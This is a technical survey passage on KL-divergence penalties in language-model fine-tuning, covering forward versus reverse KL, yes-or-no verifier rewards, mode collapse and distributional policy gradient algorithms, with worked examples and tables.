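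They also list a regularity that it does not yet explain. During training on human feedback, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || a). Reward-tilted distributions close to the base model have this property. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, a small tilt raises the average reward by about σ²/β and the KL to about σ²/(2β²), so the gain is about σ√(2 KL). But a policy partway through training need not be a reward-tilted distribution.

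A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, raises a more basic objection. They call staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and would rather put everything that matters, including diversity, into the reward and optimize it. Another commenter replies that people may never be able to give good feedback on some questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that in those cases conditioning a predictor of existing text is safer than optimizing flawed feedback. Korbak answers that the choice depends on whether the model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The mathematics cannot settle this, because it shows what posterior follows from a given prior but doesn't justify using web text as the prior.

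### Yes-or-no rewards

When the reward is a verifier b(x), all distributions that produce only correct texts tie for the highest average reward, however varied or repetitive they are. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies this tie as the central problem with training without a KL penalty.

A penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered distribution, f(x) = a(x) b(x)/s, where s is the base model's success rate, because it is the closest of them to the base model. The target's success rate follows from the formula for the share of women in the biography example, with 1/β in place of λ:

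μ = s exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s exp(1/β))

Correct texts keep their relative probabilities, so p(x) = μ f(x) for each of them. This gives the forward KL between the filtered distribution and the target directly:

KL(f || p) = Σₓ f(x) log( f(x) / (μ f(x)) ) = −log μ

As β falls to 0, μ rises to 1 and KL(f || p) falls to 0. It is 0.11 nats when μ is 0.9 and 0.01 nats when μ is 0.99. The reverse divergence, KL(p || f), is infinite for every positive β because p still gives probability 1 − μ to incorrect texts, to which f gives zero.

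The same asymmetry limits which objective a developer can use for training. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, however small, so KL(π || f) is infinite for all such policies and cannot be used to rank them. KL(f || π) does not have this problem. Dymetman concludes that a method based on reverse KL can only approach the filtered distribution through a series of tilted targets, whereas forward KL can target it directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) accordingly starts from the filtered distribution as an explicit target for training on reasoning problems.

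When β is just above zero, the objective also only slightly favors the filtered distribution, and at β = 0 that distribution is again tied with every other one that always succeeds. Suppose that the base model succeeds 10% of the time and that one particular correct answer makes up 1% of its outputs. Always giving that answer has a KL divergence from the base model of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, compared with log 10 ≈ 2.3 for the filtered distribution. With β = 0.001, the difference in the objective is 0.0023, so collapsing onto a single answer lowers it about as much as failing 0.23% of the time. Dymetman argues that optimizing this objective tends to produce mode collapse in a network that cannot represent f exactly.

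### Choosing β through the success rate

In terms of odds, the formula for μ is simple. Tilting multiplies the base model's odds of success, s/(1 − s), by exp(1/β). Solving for β gives

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( s/(1 − s) )

For a target success rate of 90%, the first logarithm is log 9 ≈ 2.20. If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, the second logarithm is −2.20, so 1/β ≈ 4.39 and β ≈ 0.23. If it succeeds half the time, the second logarithm is zero and β ≈ 0.46.

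The KL cost also has the same form as in the biography example:

KL(p || a) = μ log(μ/s) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − s) )

As μ approaches 1, the cost rises to −log s, the cost of the filtered distribution.

| Base success rate s | β for a 90% target | KL cost at 90% | KL cost at 100% | Target success rate with β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 44% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 90% |
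| 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 98.7% |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 | 99.9% |

The last column shows why a fixed β sets different targets for different base models. If two laboratories both report β = 0.23, one may be training a weak model toward 44% success and the other a strong model toward nearly 100%. Comparing their results cannot separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the target. Targets also vary within a single run, since each prompt has its own success rate. With β = 0.23, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a target of 44%, and one that it solves half the time gets 98.7%. At β = 0.001 these differences nearly disappear, because the target is almost fully correct for any problem the model can realistically solve.

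Dymetman suggests choosing μ first, estimating s from a batch of the base model's outputs, and calculating β from the two. The estimate does not have to be very precise. If the true success rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 outputs will typically fall between 7% and 13%. Aiming for 90% with estimates of 7% and 13% gives targets with actual success rates of 93% and 87%, respectively.

The formula applies to rewards of 0 and 1, but GRPO, a popular algorithm, normalizes them. It subtracts the average reward for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer becomes 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the policy's current success rate. The gap is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time, so the same β allows a larger change on very hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025)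 analyzes a version without clipping, which limits the size of each update, and assumes that every round reaches its optimum. The optimal policy after each round is still a reward-tilted distribution, but its tilt depends on the success rate in the previous round. With a base success rate of 10% and β = 1, the success rate settles at about 45%, compared with 23% for the unnormalized reward.

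## Covering and seeking modes when the model cannot fit the target

The case for forward KL depends on what happens when a policy cannot reproduce its target exactly. A target may have several modes, which are groups of high-probability outputs, such as different ways of proving a theorem. Researchers call forward KL mass-covering because minimizing it spreads the policy over all the modes, and reverse KL mode-seeking because minimizing it can leave the policy on only one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, draws the typical conclusion that reverse KL causes mode collapse and that forward KL would be ideal if it were tractable.

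The argument has four premises:

1. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for missing part of the target, and reverse KL does not.
2. The policy cannot match the target exactly.
3. Training gets close to the minimum of whichever divergence it uses.
4. The target itself is diverse.

### What each direction penalizes

The policy that never wrote about women left out half of its target distribution, so its forward KL was infinite but its reverse KL was only log 2 ≈ 0.69. The same holds for any policy that never produces outputs that hold half of the target's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

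The opposite happens with a policy that keeps the target's proportions but puts 10% of its probability on texts outside the target, such as wrong answers. As with the tilted targets for yes-or-no rewards, its forward KL is only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, while its reverse KL is infinite. Even if the policy is wrong half the time, its forward KL is only 0.69. Forward KL therefore favors coverage over precision, a drawback that Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge even as they argue for moving away from reverse KL.

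Forward KL also depends little on how unlikely the stray texts are under the base model. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with a base model that is a single bell curve and a policy that moves 5% of its probability to an invented mode six standard deviations away. The whole policy had also drifted slightly, which alone gave a divergence of 0.043 in both directions. The invented mode raised the forward KL to 0.094 and the reverse KL to 0.745. Moving the mode farther away left its contribution to the forward KL at about 0.05, while its contribution to the reverse KL grew with the square of the distance.

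Other divergences lie between these extremes. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a family that approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = 0.5, the divergence is finite for both of the policies above:

| Divergence | Policy that omits half of the target | Policy with 10% outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α → 0) | infinite | 0.105 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.21 |
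| Reverse KL (α → 1) | 0.69 | infinite |

Some papers overstate what forward KL guarantees. *TMPO* (2026), which trains diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL is below δ, no output's probability differs from its target by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL, although the paper presents it as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer. The bound is also too loose to protect rare modes. At δ = 0.01, it allows an error of 7 percentage points, which is enough to remove a mode with 1% of the target's probability.

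The main difference between forward and reverse KL is how they treat a rare mode. If a mode has 1% of the target's probability, a policy that drops it entirely can have a reverse KL of about 0.01, while a policy with a forward KL of 0.01 must still give it a probability of at least about 0.16%.

### Why a language model rarely fits its target exactly

If the policy can match the target, forward and reverse KL both reach zero when it does, so the best policy is the same for either direction. Under misspecification, where no setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the target, the best policy can depend strongly on the divergence, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*.

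*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the textbook case, in which one bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL centers the curve midway between the peaks and gives it the target's total variance. Minimizing reverse KL places it on one peak. For equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the divergences are:

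| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve centered on 0 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve covers both peaks, but its most probable output is 0, where its density is about 28 times the target's. When GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution that could assign any probability to each outcome, minimizing either forward or reverse KL recovered the whole target.

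A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, but it has to write one token at a time. For the filtered distribution f, which keeps only the base model's texts that pass a test, the exact next-token probability is

f(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = a(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · S(x₁, …, xₜ) / S(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where S is the probability that the base model, continuing from those tokens, ends up with a text that passes. Suppose the base model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and goes on to pass 1% of the time after the first and 11% after the second. Before the choice, S is 0.006 + 0.044 = 0.05, so f gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. To match f, a policy must forecast at every step how the rest of the text will turn out.

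That forecast can be impossible to compute in the time available. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a standard model's computation per token is polynomial, meaning it is bounded by a fixed power of the text's length. The model therefore cannot represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that, no matter how much data and computation go into training it.

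*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar limit for filtered distributions. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If so, there are base models and tests for which no such policy can produce exactly the texts that pass, let alone give them the right probabilities. For example, each text might consist of a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which the test checks. The filtered distribution contains only solvable puzzles, so the policy would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before writing the solution.

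*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that computing the exact partition function is intractable in general, even when the only condition is how a text of fixed length must end. The computation is tractable for first-order Markov models, in which each token depends only on the one before.

These worst-case results show that no efficient model can fit every target, but they do not measure how far a particular policy is from an ordinary target. For a test as simple as whether a text contains a given word, Dymetman says only that researchers suspect no efficient model can fit the target.

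### Dymetman's three-token experiment

Dymetman built an example of misspecification that is small enough to compute exactly. Each text has three tokens, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible texts. A text passes if its first and last tokens match, which happens in 9 of the 27. The base model has random, mildly uneven probabilities, and about 35% of the texts it generates pass.

The policy is a bigram model, which generates each token based only on the previous one. It therefore cannot represent the filtered distribution, in which the third token always repeats the first.

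Dymetman trained this policy to maximize the pass rate minus β KL(π || a), and repeated the training with weaker and weaker penalties:

| β | Entropy | Most probable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with about 19 texts in use |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

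Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for n equally likely texts it is log n. The filtered distribution's entropy is about 2.0, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely texts. At the weakest penalty, the policy's entropy is 0.04, close to the zero it would be if the policy always produced the same text.

By then the policy almost always passes, but it is far from the filtered distribution. The total variation distance between them, the share of probability that would have to move to make them match, is 0.67. Dymetman found another bigram policy with a distance of 0.37, so bigram models can get much closer. The collapsed policy's forward KL from the filtered distribution is 6.3, while the lowest for any bigram policy is 1.02.

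That forward-KL optimum keeps its coverage, but only 39% of its texts pass, barely more than the base model's 35%. Its forward KL is also barely lower than the base model's, which is −log 0.35 ≈ 1.05. To minimize forward KL, a bigram policy must copy how often each token follows another in the filtered distribution. Its third token then has the right frequencies given the second, but it matches the first only by chance, which happens a little over a third of the time with three fairly balanced tokens.

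The pattern held for eight random base models. With β = 0.02, the policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, and their total variation distance averaged 0.70, although 0.36 was achievable. The forward-KL optimum passed 43% of the time on average.

The example probably exaggerates misspecification. The base model's third token depends on both earlier ones, so the bigram policy cannot reproduce even the base model. In real training, the policy usually starts as an exact copy of the base model.

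### Collapse that misspecification does not explain

The final policy in Dymetman's table is not the best bigram policy for its own objective. A bigram policy that always repeats the previous token writes only 000, 111 and 222, all of which pass. These three texts make up about 51% of the filtered distribution. If the policy writes them in proportion to their filtered probabilities, its reverse KL to that distribution is −log 0.51 ≈ 0.67. A policy that writes only 000, which has about a third of the filtered distribution's probability, has a reverse KL of about 1.1. Both policies always pass, so the three-text policy has the higher penalized reward at every β.

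Misspecification explains much of the loss. In a bigram policy that always passes, the middle token must determine the outer ones, so the policy can produce at most three texts. The loss of two more texts must come from the path that training took.

Dymetman also reports collapse in a policy that could fit the target. When each token could depend on all the earlier ones, gradient ascent under a weak penalty still ended near a single text. The success rate rises so steeply at the start of training that it pulls the policy toward one passing text before the policy can get near the target. Starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

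The gradients help explain why a collapsed policy recovers so slowly. Take a model with a separate adjustable score for each text, where a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient descent changes the score of x in proportion to

p(x) − π(x) for forward KL

π(x) [ log(p(x)/π(x)) + KL(π || p) ] for reverse KL

Suppose the target gives each of two texts a probability of 0.5. If the policy's probability for one of them falls to 1%, the forward-KL expression for that text is 0.49 and the reverse-KL expression is 0.045. If that probability falls to one in a million, the forward-KL expression is about 0.5 and the reverse-KL expression is about 0.000014. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyzes single steps in the same kind of model. Under certain conditions, a reverse-KL step moves probability more aggressively than a forward-KL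 step, and it may raise the probability of only some of the outcomes that have equal target probabilities.

Go and colleagues tested GPT-2-scale models where the policy had the same architecture as the target and could fit it. Under reverse KL, the policy's entropy dropped sharply early in training, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Mode-seeking can therefore be temporary when the policy has enough capacity and trains long enough.

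Forward KL can be hard to train on because, without samples from the target, developers usually have to estimate its gradient from the policy's samples. A text that the policy rarely generates then rarely appears in a batch, and receives a very large weight when it does. In tests that required a particular word to appear, Go and colleagues found that training on forward KL ended with a worse forward KL than training on any of the other divergences they could apply. They suspected that noisy gradients were the cause. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did comparatively badly, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

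Go and colleagues found the expected trade-off across their tasks. Policies trained with reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference more often but had lower entropy, and those trained with forward KL did the reverse. Higher entropy did not always mean more diverse text. In the word tests, they found no significant difference in diversity among the generated sentences.

Better optimization may not be available either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that, for a simple class of autoregressive models, efficient algorithms cannot avoid amplifying the error that misspecification causes. The proof relies on an assumption about the hardness of learning from noisy data.

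### When the target itself has one mode

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of KL is not the main cause of mode collapse, because the usual target is already concentrated on one mode. A small β turns slight differences in reward into very large differences in probability, and when correct answers receive equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's preferences among them. Switching to forward KL does not help with such a target, because forward KL covers only what the target contains.

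To test this on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Under the ordinary penalized objective, all but one of the runs, which covered a range of penalties and random seeds, ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. The researchers then changed the rewards so that the target gave both answers equal probability. Many runs now produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, and diversity improved under both forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties.

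The results with changed rewards are good evidence that the target matters. The original collapse is weaker evidence, because the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. If the base model favored 1 by three to one, for example, a policy that matched the target would still answer 2 a quarter of the time. A run that settled on 2 cannot have matched a target that favored 1. Those runs look more like the training failure in Dymetman's experiment.

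*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to something other than the direction of KL. It argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common. Without a KL penalty, the policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Adding the penalty pulls the policy toward the base model, but the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

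Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *The Choice of Divergence*. Models trained on verifiable rewards often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Li and colleagues blame the decline on objectives that use reverse KL or no divergence term at all.

Which explanation applies depends on the target. When a learned reward gives every answer a slightly different score and β is tiny, the target has one dominant mode, and GX-Chen and colleagues' objection is decisive. With a yes-or-no reward, the target can be as varied as the base model's correct answers. In the bigram experiment, the target had an entropy of about 2.0, so the target cannot explain why the policy's entropy was 0.04. A developer can often distinguish the two cases by comparing the rewards and base-model probabilities of several good answers, which determine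 the answers' relative probabilities under the target.

### Forward KL as a penalty

Like the usual penalty it replaces, KL(a || π) measures departure from the base model, not misfit to a chosen target, although some papers describe the replacement as a switch to forward KL. A penalty that protects coverage of the base model also protects its mistakes, since they are among the texts it produces. Li and colleagues' proposed remedy is of this kind because it measures divergence from the initial model.

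With a yes-or-no reward, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy under KL(a || π), β a(x)/(Λ − r(x)), multiplies the probability of every correct text by one constant and that of every incorrect text by another. The usual penalty does the same, so both optima keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, and they differ only in the success rate at a given β:

| β, with a base success rate of 10% | Success rate under KL(π \|\| a) | Success rate under KL(a \|\| π) |
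|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.001 | effectively 100% | 99.91% |

At equal success rates, the two optimal policies are identical. So if a forward-KL penalty produces more varied correct answers in practice, the extra variety must come from the training process or from the limits of the policy.

A forward-KL penalty also does little to keep the policy from producing strange texts that happen to get a high reward. Moving 10% of the policy's probability to texts that the base model would almost never write, while keeping the rest in proportion, raises the penalty by only about 0.105β, however unlikely those texts were. With a KL(π || a) penalty, the increase is larger the less likely the texts are under the base model.

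Experiments that compare the two penalties therefore provide little evidence about forward KL to a target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and got better results with KL(π || a) than with KL(a || π), probably because the latter kept entropy higher than was useful. That comparison did not fit the policy to an explicit target. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some methods, including GRPO, may have accidentally estimated KL(a || π) when their developers intended KL(π || a), so a paper's description of its penalty may not match its code.

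## Distributional policy gradient algorithms

Forward KL averages over texts from the target, but a developer usually has no such texts. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) algorithms draw texts from a model that is easy to sample from, often the policy itself, and use importance weights to correct for the difference between that model and the target.

### The gradient of forward KL

Let ∇ log π(x) be the gradient of a text's log-probability, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make x more probable. Only the cross-entropy part of forward KL depends on the policy, so

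∇KL(p || π) = −Σₓ p(x) ∇ log π(x)

With texts from p, a developer could follow this gradient by ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which Parshakova and colleagues call distillation. Without them, the developer can multiply and divide each term by π(x) and write p(x) as P(x)/Z:

∇KL(p || π) = −(1/Z) Σₓ π(x) · (P(x)/π(x)) · ∇ log π(x)

= −(1/Z) E[ (P(x)/π(x)) ∇ log π(x) ], with x drawn from π

This is an average over texts drawn from the policy, so the developer can estimate it by sampling. Each text's gradient is weighted in proportion to P(x)/π(x), and the developer can compute both P(x) and π(x) for any text. Z is the same for every text and only rescales the step, so the learning rate can absorb it.

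Suppose texts A and B are equally probable under the target, but the policy generates A half as often as B. Each sample of A then gets twice the weight of a sample of B, which corrects for the difference. This correction fails only for texts that the policy can never generate, and an ordinary language model gives every text some probability.

### Why the weight is not a reward

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, raises the average of a reward R(x) by following E[R(x) ∇ log π(x)]. The DPG formula has the same form, with P(x)/π(x) in place of R(x). But DPG cannot be maximizing the average of P(x)/π(x), because that average is the same for every policy:

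E[P(x)/π(x)] = Σₓ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σₓ P(x) = Z

Korbak and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with distribution matching and trace the difference to REINFORCE's assumption that a text's reward stays the same when the policy changes. If the reward depends on the policy, the gradient has an extra term, E[∇R(x)]. This term is zero for the KL-penalized reward. For the reward P(x)/π(x), it equals −E[(P(x)/π(x)) ∇ log π(x)], which cancels the REINFORCE term exactly, as it must if the average reward is constant. DPG leaves out the extra term, and the remaining term gives the direction that lowers forward KL.

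Dividing by π(x) makes a large practical difference. When Khalifa and colleagues used P(x) itself as the reward, GPT-2 produced the same sentence 10,000 times. That sentence kept its high reward however often the policy repeated it. The weight P(x)/π(x) instead falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce a sentence. When the policy matches the target, every text the target can produce has the same weight, Z.

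### KL-adaptive DPG

Parshakova and colleagues first sampled from the policy at every update, and found that training had difficulty converging. They suspected that part of the problem was the constant change in the distribution that supplied the samples. They therefore sampled from a separate proposal q, which changes only occasionally, and used P(x)/q(x) as the weight. Khalifa and colleagues' version, KL-adaptive DPG, works as follows:

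1. Set both the policy π and the proposal q to the base model a.
2. Sample a batch of texts from q.
3. Give each text the weight P(x)/q(x).
4. Move the policy's parameters along the weighted sum of the gradients ∇ log π(x).
5. After a number of batches, estimate KL(p || π) and KL(p || q). If the policy is closer to the target, replace q with a copy of the policy. Otherwise keep q.
6. Return to step 2.

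Parshakova and colleagues replaced the proposal with the policy when the policy predicted held-out data better. Khalifa and colleagues had no data from their target distributions, so they estimated the divergences from weighted samples instead.

When the target is the filtered distribution, P(x)/a(x) equals b(x), so the first round is maximum-likelihood training on the base model's texts that pass the test. If one text in a thousand passes, the other 999 contribute nothing. Once the algorithm adopts a proposal that passes 10% of the time, a hundred times as many samples contribute. Khalifa and colleagues confirmed that training converged faster when they let the proposal change. If q equaled p, all the weights would be equal, and the algorithm would become maximum-likelihood training on fresh texts from the target.

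Parshakova and colleagues could check DPG against distillation because their binary strings were simple enough that they could sample directly from the target. Averaged over several patterns and random seeds, the cross-entropy of the DPG policies was within 2% of that of the distilled policies.

### Subtracting a baseline

Even when the policy matches the target, training with these weights keeps moving the policy at random. Every text then has weight Z, and the gradients cancel on average but not exactly in any one batch. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π(x) over the policy's own texts is zero.

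The usual baseline is the average reward. For DPG the corresponding average is Z, so Korbak and colleagues use the weight

P(x)/π(x) − Z

The weight is now positive for texts that the policy generates too rarely, negative for texts it generates too often, and zero for every text once the policy matches the target. Because Z never changes, the developer can pool estimates of it from the whole of training, whereas the average reward in REINFORCE changes with the policy and has to be estimated again after each update.

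With a separate proposal, subtracting Z from P(x)/q(x) would bias the gradient, because the average of ∇ log π(x) over texts from q is not generally zero. The baseline needs an importance weight of its own, and the full weight becomes

P(x)/q(x) − Z π(x)/q(x)

The average absolute value of this weight is 2Z times the total variation distance between the policy and the target, so a developer can track progress with numbers the algorithm already computes.

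### One update by hand

For example, the base model might give three texts, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A fails a test, while B and C pass. Then P is 0 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. These sum to Z = 0.4, so the target gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25. The policy starts as the base model, so P(x)/π(x) is 0 for A and 1 for B and C. Subtracting Z gives a weight of −0.4 for A and 0.6 for both B and C.

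As in the earlier softmax example, let the policy have a separate score for each text. The gradient of log π(B) is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's own score, and −0.6 and −0.1 for the scores of A and C. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives the change in the scores of A, B and C for every text that might be sampled:

| Sampled text | Probability | Change without the baseline | Change with the baseline |
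|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.16, 0.12, 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.60, 0.70, −0.10 | −0.36, 0.42, −0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.60, −0.30, 0.90 | −0.36, −0.18, 0.54 |
| Average | | −0.24, 0.18, 0.06 | −0.24, 0.18, 0.06 |

The average changes are the same with and without the baseline, but the baseline reduces their variance, summed over the three scores, from 0.29 to 0.07. Without the baseline, sampling A also leaves the scores unchanged, although A is the text the policy should stop writing.

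Dividing the average change by Z gives −0.60, 0.45 and 0.15, the values of p(x) − π(x) for the three texts. Adding these to the scores changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13 and lowers the forward KL from 0.92 to 0.45.

REINFORCE with the test as its reward would make the same first update, because P(x)/π(x) equals b(x) as long as the policy is still the base model. The algorithms differ from the next update on. B is now about 4 times as probable as C, compared with 3 times under the target. In DPG, the weights before the baseline are 0.58 for B and 0.79 for C, so a sample of C now counts for more. In REINFORCE, both still earn 1. If each update follows the average gradient with the same step size, the ratio of B to C develops as follows:

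| Updates | DPG | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

With DPG, the ratio starts to fall at the fourth update and returns to 3. With REINFORCE, the ratio keeps growing because B's score rises faster as B becomes more probable, and no part of the update favors the rarer text.

### The variance experiment

Korbak and colleagues found that adding the baseline to KL-adaptive DPG reduced the variance of the gradient estimates on two tasks, each run with three random seeds. They then trained GPT-2 to include the word "amazing" in every text, using batches of 256 to 2,048 samples. With the baseline, batches of 256 needed about 1 million samples to reach a success rate of 50%, while batches of 2,048 needed about 4 million but only about half as many updates. Without the baseline, batches of 256 never reached 50%.

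Small batches are unreliable on this task because the word is rare. If it appears in one text in a thousand, 77% of the first batches of 256 do not contain it, and without a baseline those batches have no effect. Korbak and colleagues list a lower rate of one in ten thousand.

The baseline helps more as the policy passes the test more often. If a policy passes with probability μ, gives passing texts the right relative probabilities, and is itself the source of the training samples, subtracting Z multiplies the average squared weight by 1 − μ. This cuts it by 90% at a success rate of 90%, but by only 0.1% at a rate of one in a thousand. The size of the weights therefore does not fully explain why small batches failed so early without the baseline. The paper also gives no error bars, although it reports that results hardly varied between seeds.

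### A partition function for every prompt

For prompted models, where each prompt c has its own target P_c(x)/Z_c, Korbak and colleagues developed conditional DPG, which minimizes the average forward KL over a collection of prompts. Its gradient is

−E[ P_c(x) / (Z_c π(x | c)) · ∇ log π(x | c) ]

with c drawn from the collection and x from the policy's answers to c. The learning rate can no longer absorb the partition function, because Z_c differs between prompts. Leaving it out multiplies each prompt's importance in training by Z_c, which for a yes-or-no test is the base model's success rate. A prompt on which the base model succeeds half the time would count 50 times as much as one on which it succeeds 1% of the time, so training would neglect the prompts that need it most.

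In each round, the algorithm samples a set of prompts, then samples several answers to each from the current policy. For each prompt c, it estimates Z_c as the average of P_c(x)/π(x | c) over the answers to that prompt. It then shuffles the answers to all the prompts and updates the policy on them. A small constant added to the estimate prevents division by zero when no answer passes.

Korbak and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the separate estimates with a single running average. The simplified version did clearly worse on summarization, where Z_c varied widely between documents, and its divergence from the target began to rise again partway through training. Its performance was much closer to the full algorithm's at writing Python functions that compile, where Z_c varied less.

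### Other divergences

Go and colleagues generalized DPG to f-divergences, a family that includes forward KL, reverse KL, the α-divergences and total variation distance. Each member has its own convex function f, with f(1) = 0. If the policy and the target give positive probability to the same texts, the divergence is

D_f(π || p) = Σₓ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) )

By the chain rule, the gradient of each term is p(x) f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x)/p(x). The factors of p(x) cancel, and ∇π(x) equals π(x) ∇ log π(x), which gives the f-DPG theorem:

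∇D_f(π || p) = E[ f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ log π(x) ], with x drawn from π

The theorem also covers targets that assign zero probability to some texts the policy can generate. For those texts the ratio π(x)/p(x) is infinite, and f′ takes its limiting value at infinity.

Training lowers the divergence by using −f′(π(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward in REINFORCE. Go and colleagues call this term a pseudo-reward because it changes with the policy. Their published pseudocode omits the minus sign, so following it literally would increase the divergence.

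For forward KL, f(t) = −log t and f′(t) = −1/t, so the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π(x), and the theorem gives the DPG gradient. For reverse KL, f(t) = t log t and f′(t) = log t + 1, so the pseudo-reward is log(p(x)/π(x)) − 1. If the target is the reward-tilted distribution, this becomes

r(x)/β − log( π(x)/a(x) ) − log Z − 1

Apart from the constants, this is the KL-penalized reward divided by β, so KL-penalized reinforcement learning is f-DPG with reverse KL and a reward-tilted target.

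Go and colleagues also tested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds up the KL divergences of the policy and the target from their average. The pseudo-rewards are easiest to compare after adding a constant that makes them zero when p(x) = π(x). Total variation distance needs no such constant, because its pseudo-reward is always 0.5 or −0.5 away from that point:

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Text outside the target | Text 100 times too common | Text 100 times too rare |
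|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −∞ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + p/π)/2) | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Forward KL can produce such noisy gradients because its values can be very large, like the 99 in the first row. With reverse KL, the extreme values are negative and push the policy away from texts that are unlikely under the target. Subtracting a baseline helped with all four divergences, and most with reverse KL. The pseudo-reward for total variation distance does not shrink as the policy approaches the target, and it led to poor convergence on a task where the base model started close to the target. Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because its values stay moderate in both directions.

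### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues apply the theorem to the α-divergences, with the filtered distribution as the target. The pseudo-reward is

( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

They drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and cap the rest at M = 10:

min( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, M )

As a baseline for each answer, they subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Leaving out the answer itself keeps the gradient unbiased, whereas GRPO's average includes it. Before the baseline, the values are:

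| p(x)/π(x) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (incorrect answer) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 (99 without the cap) | 9 | 0.005 |

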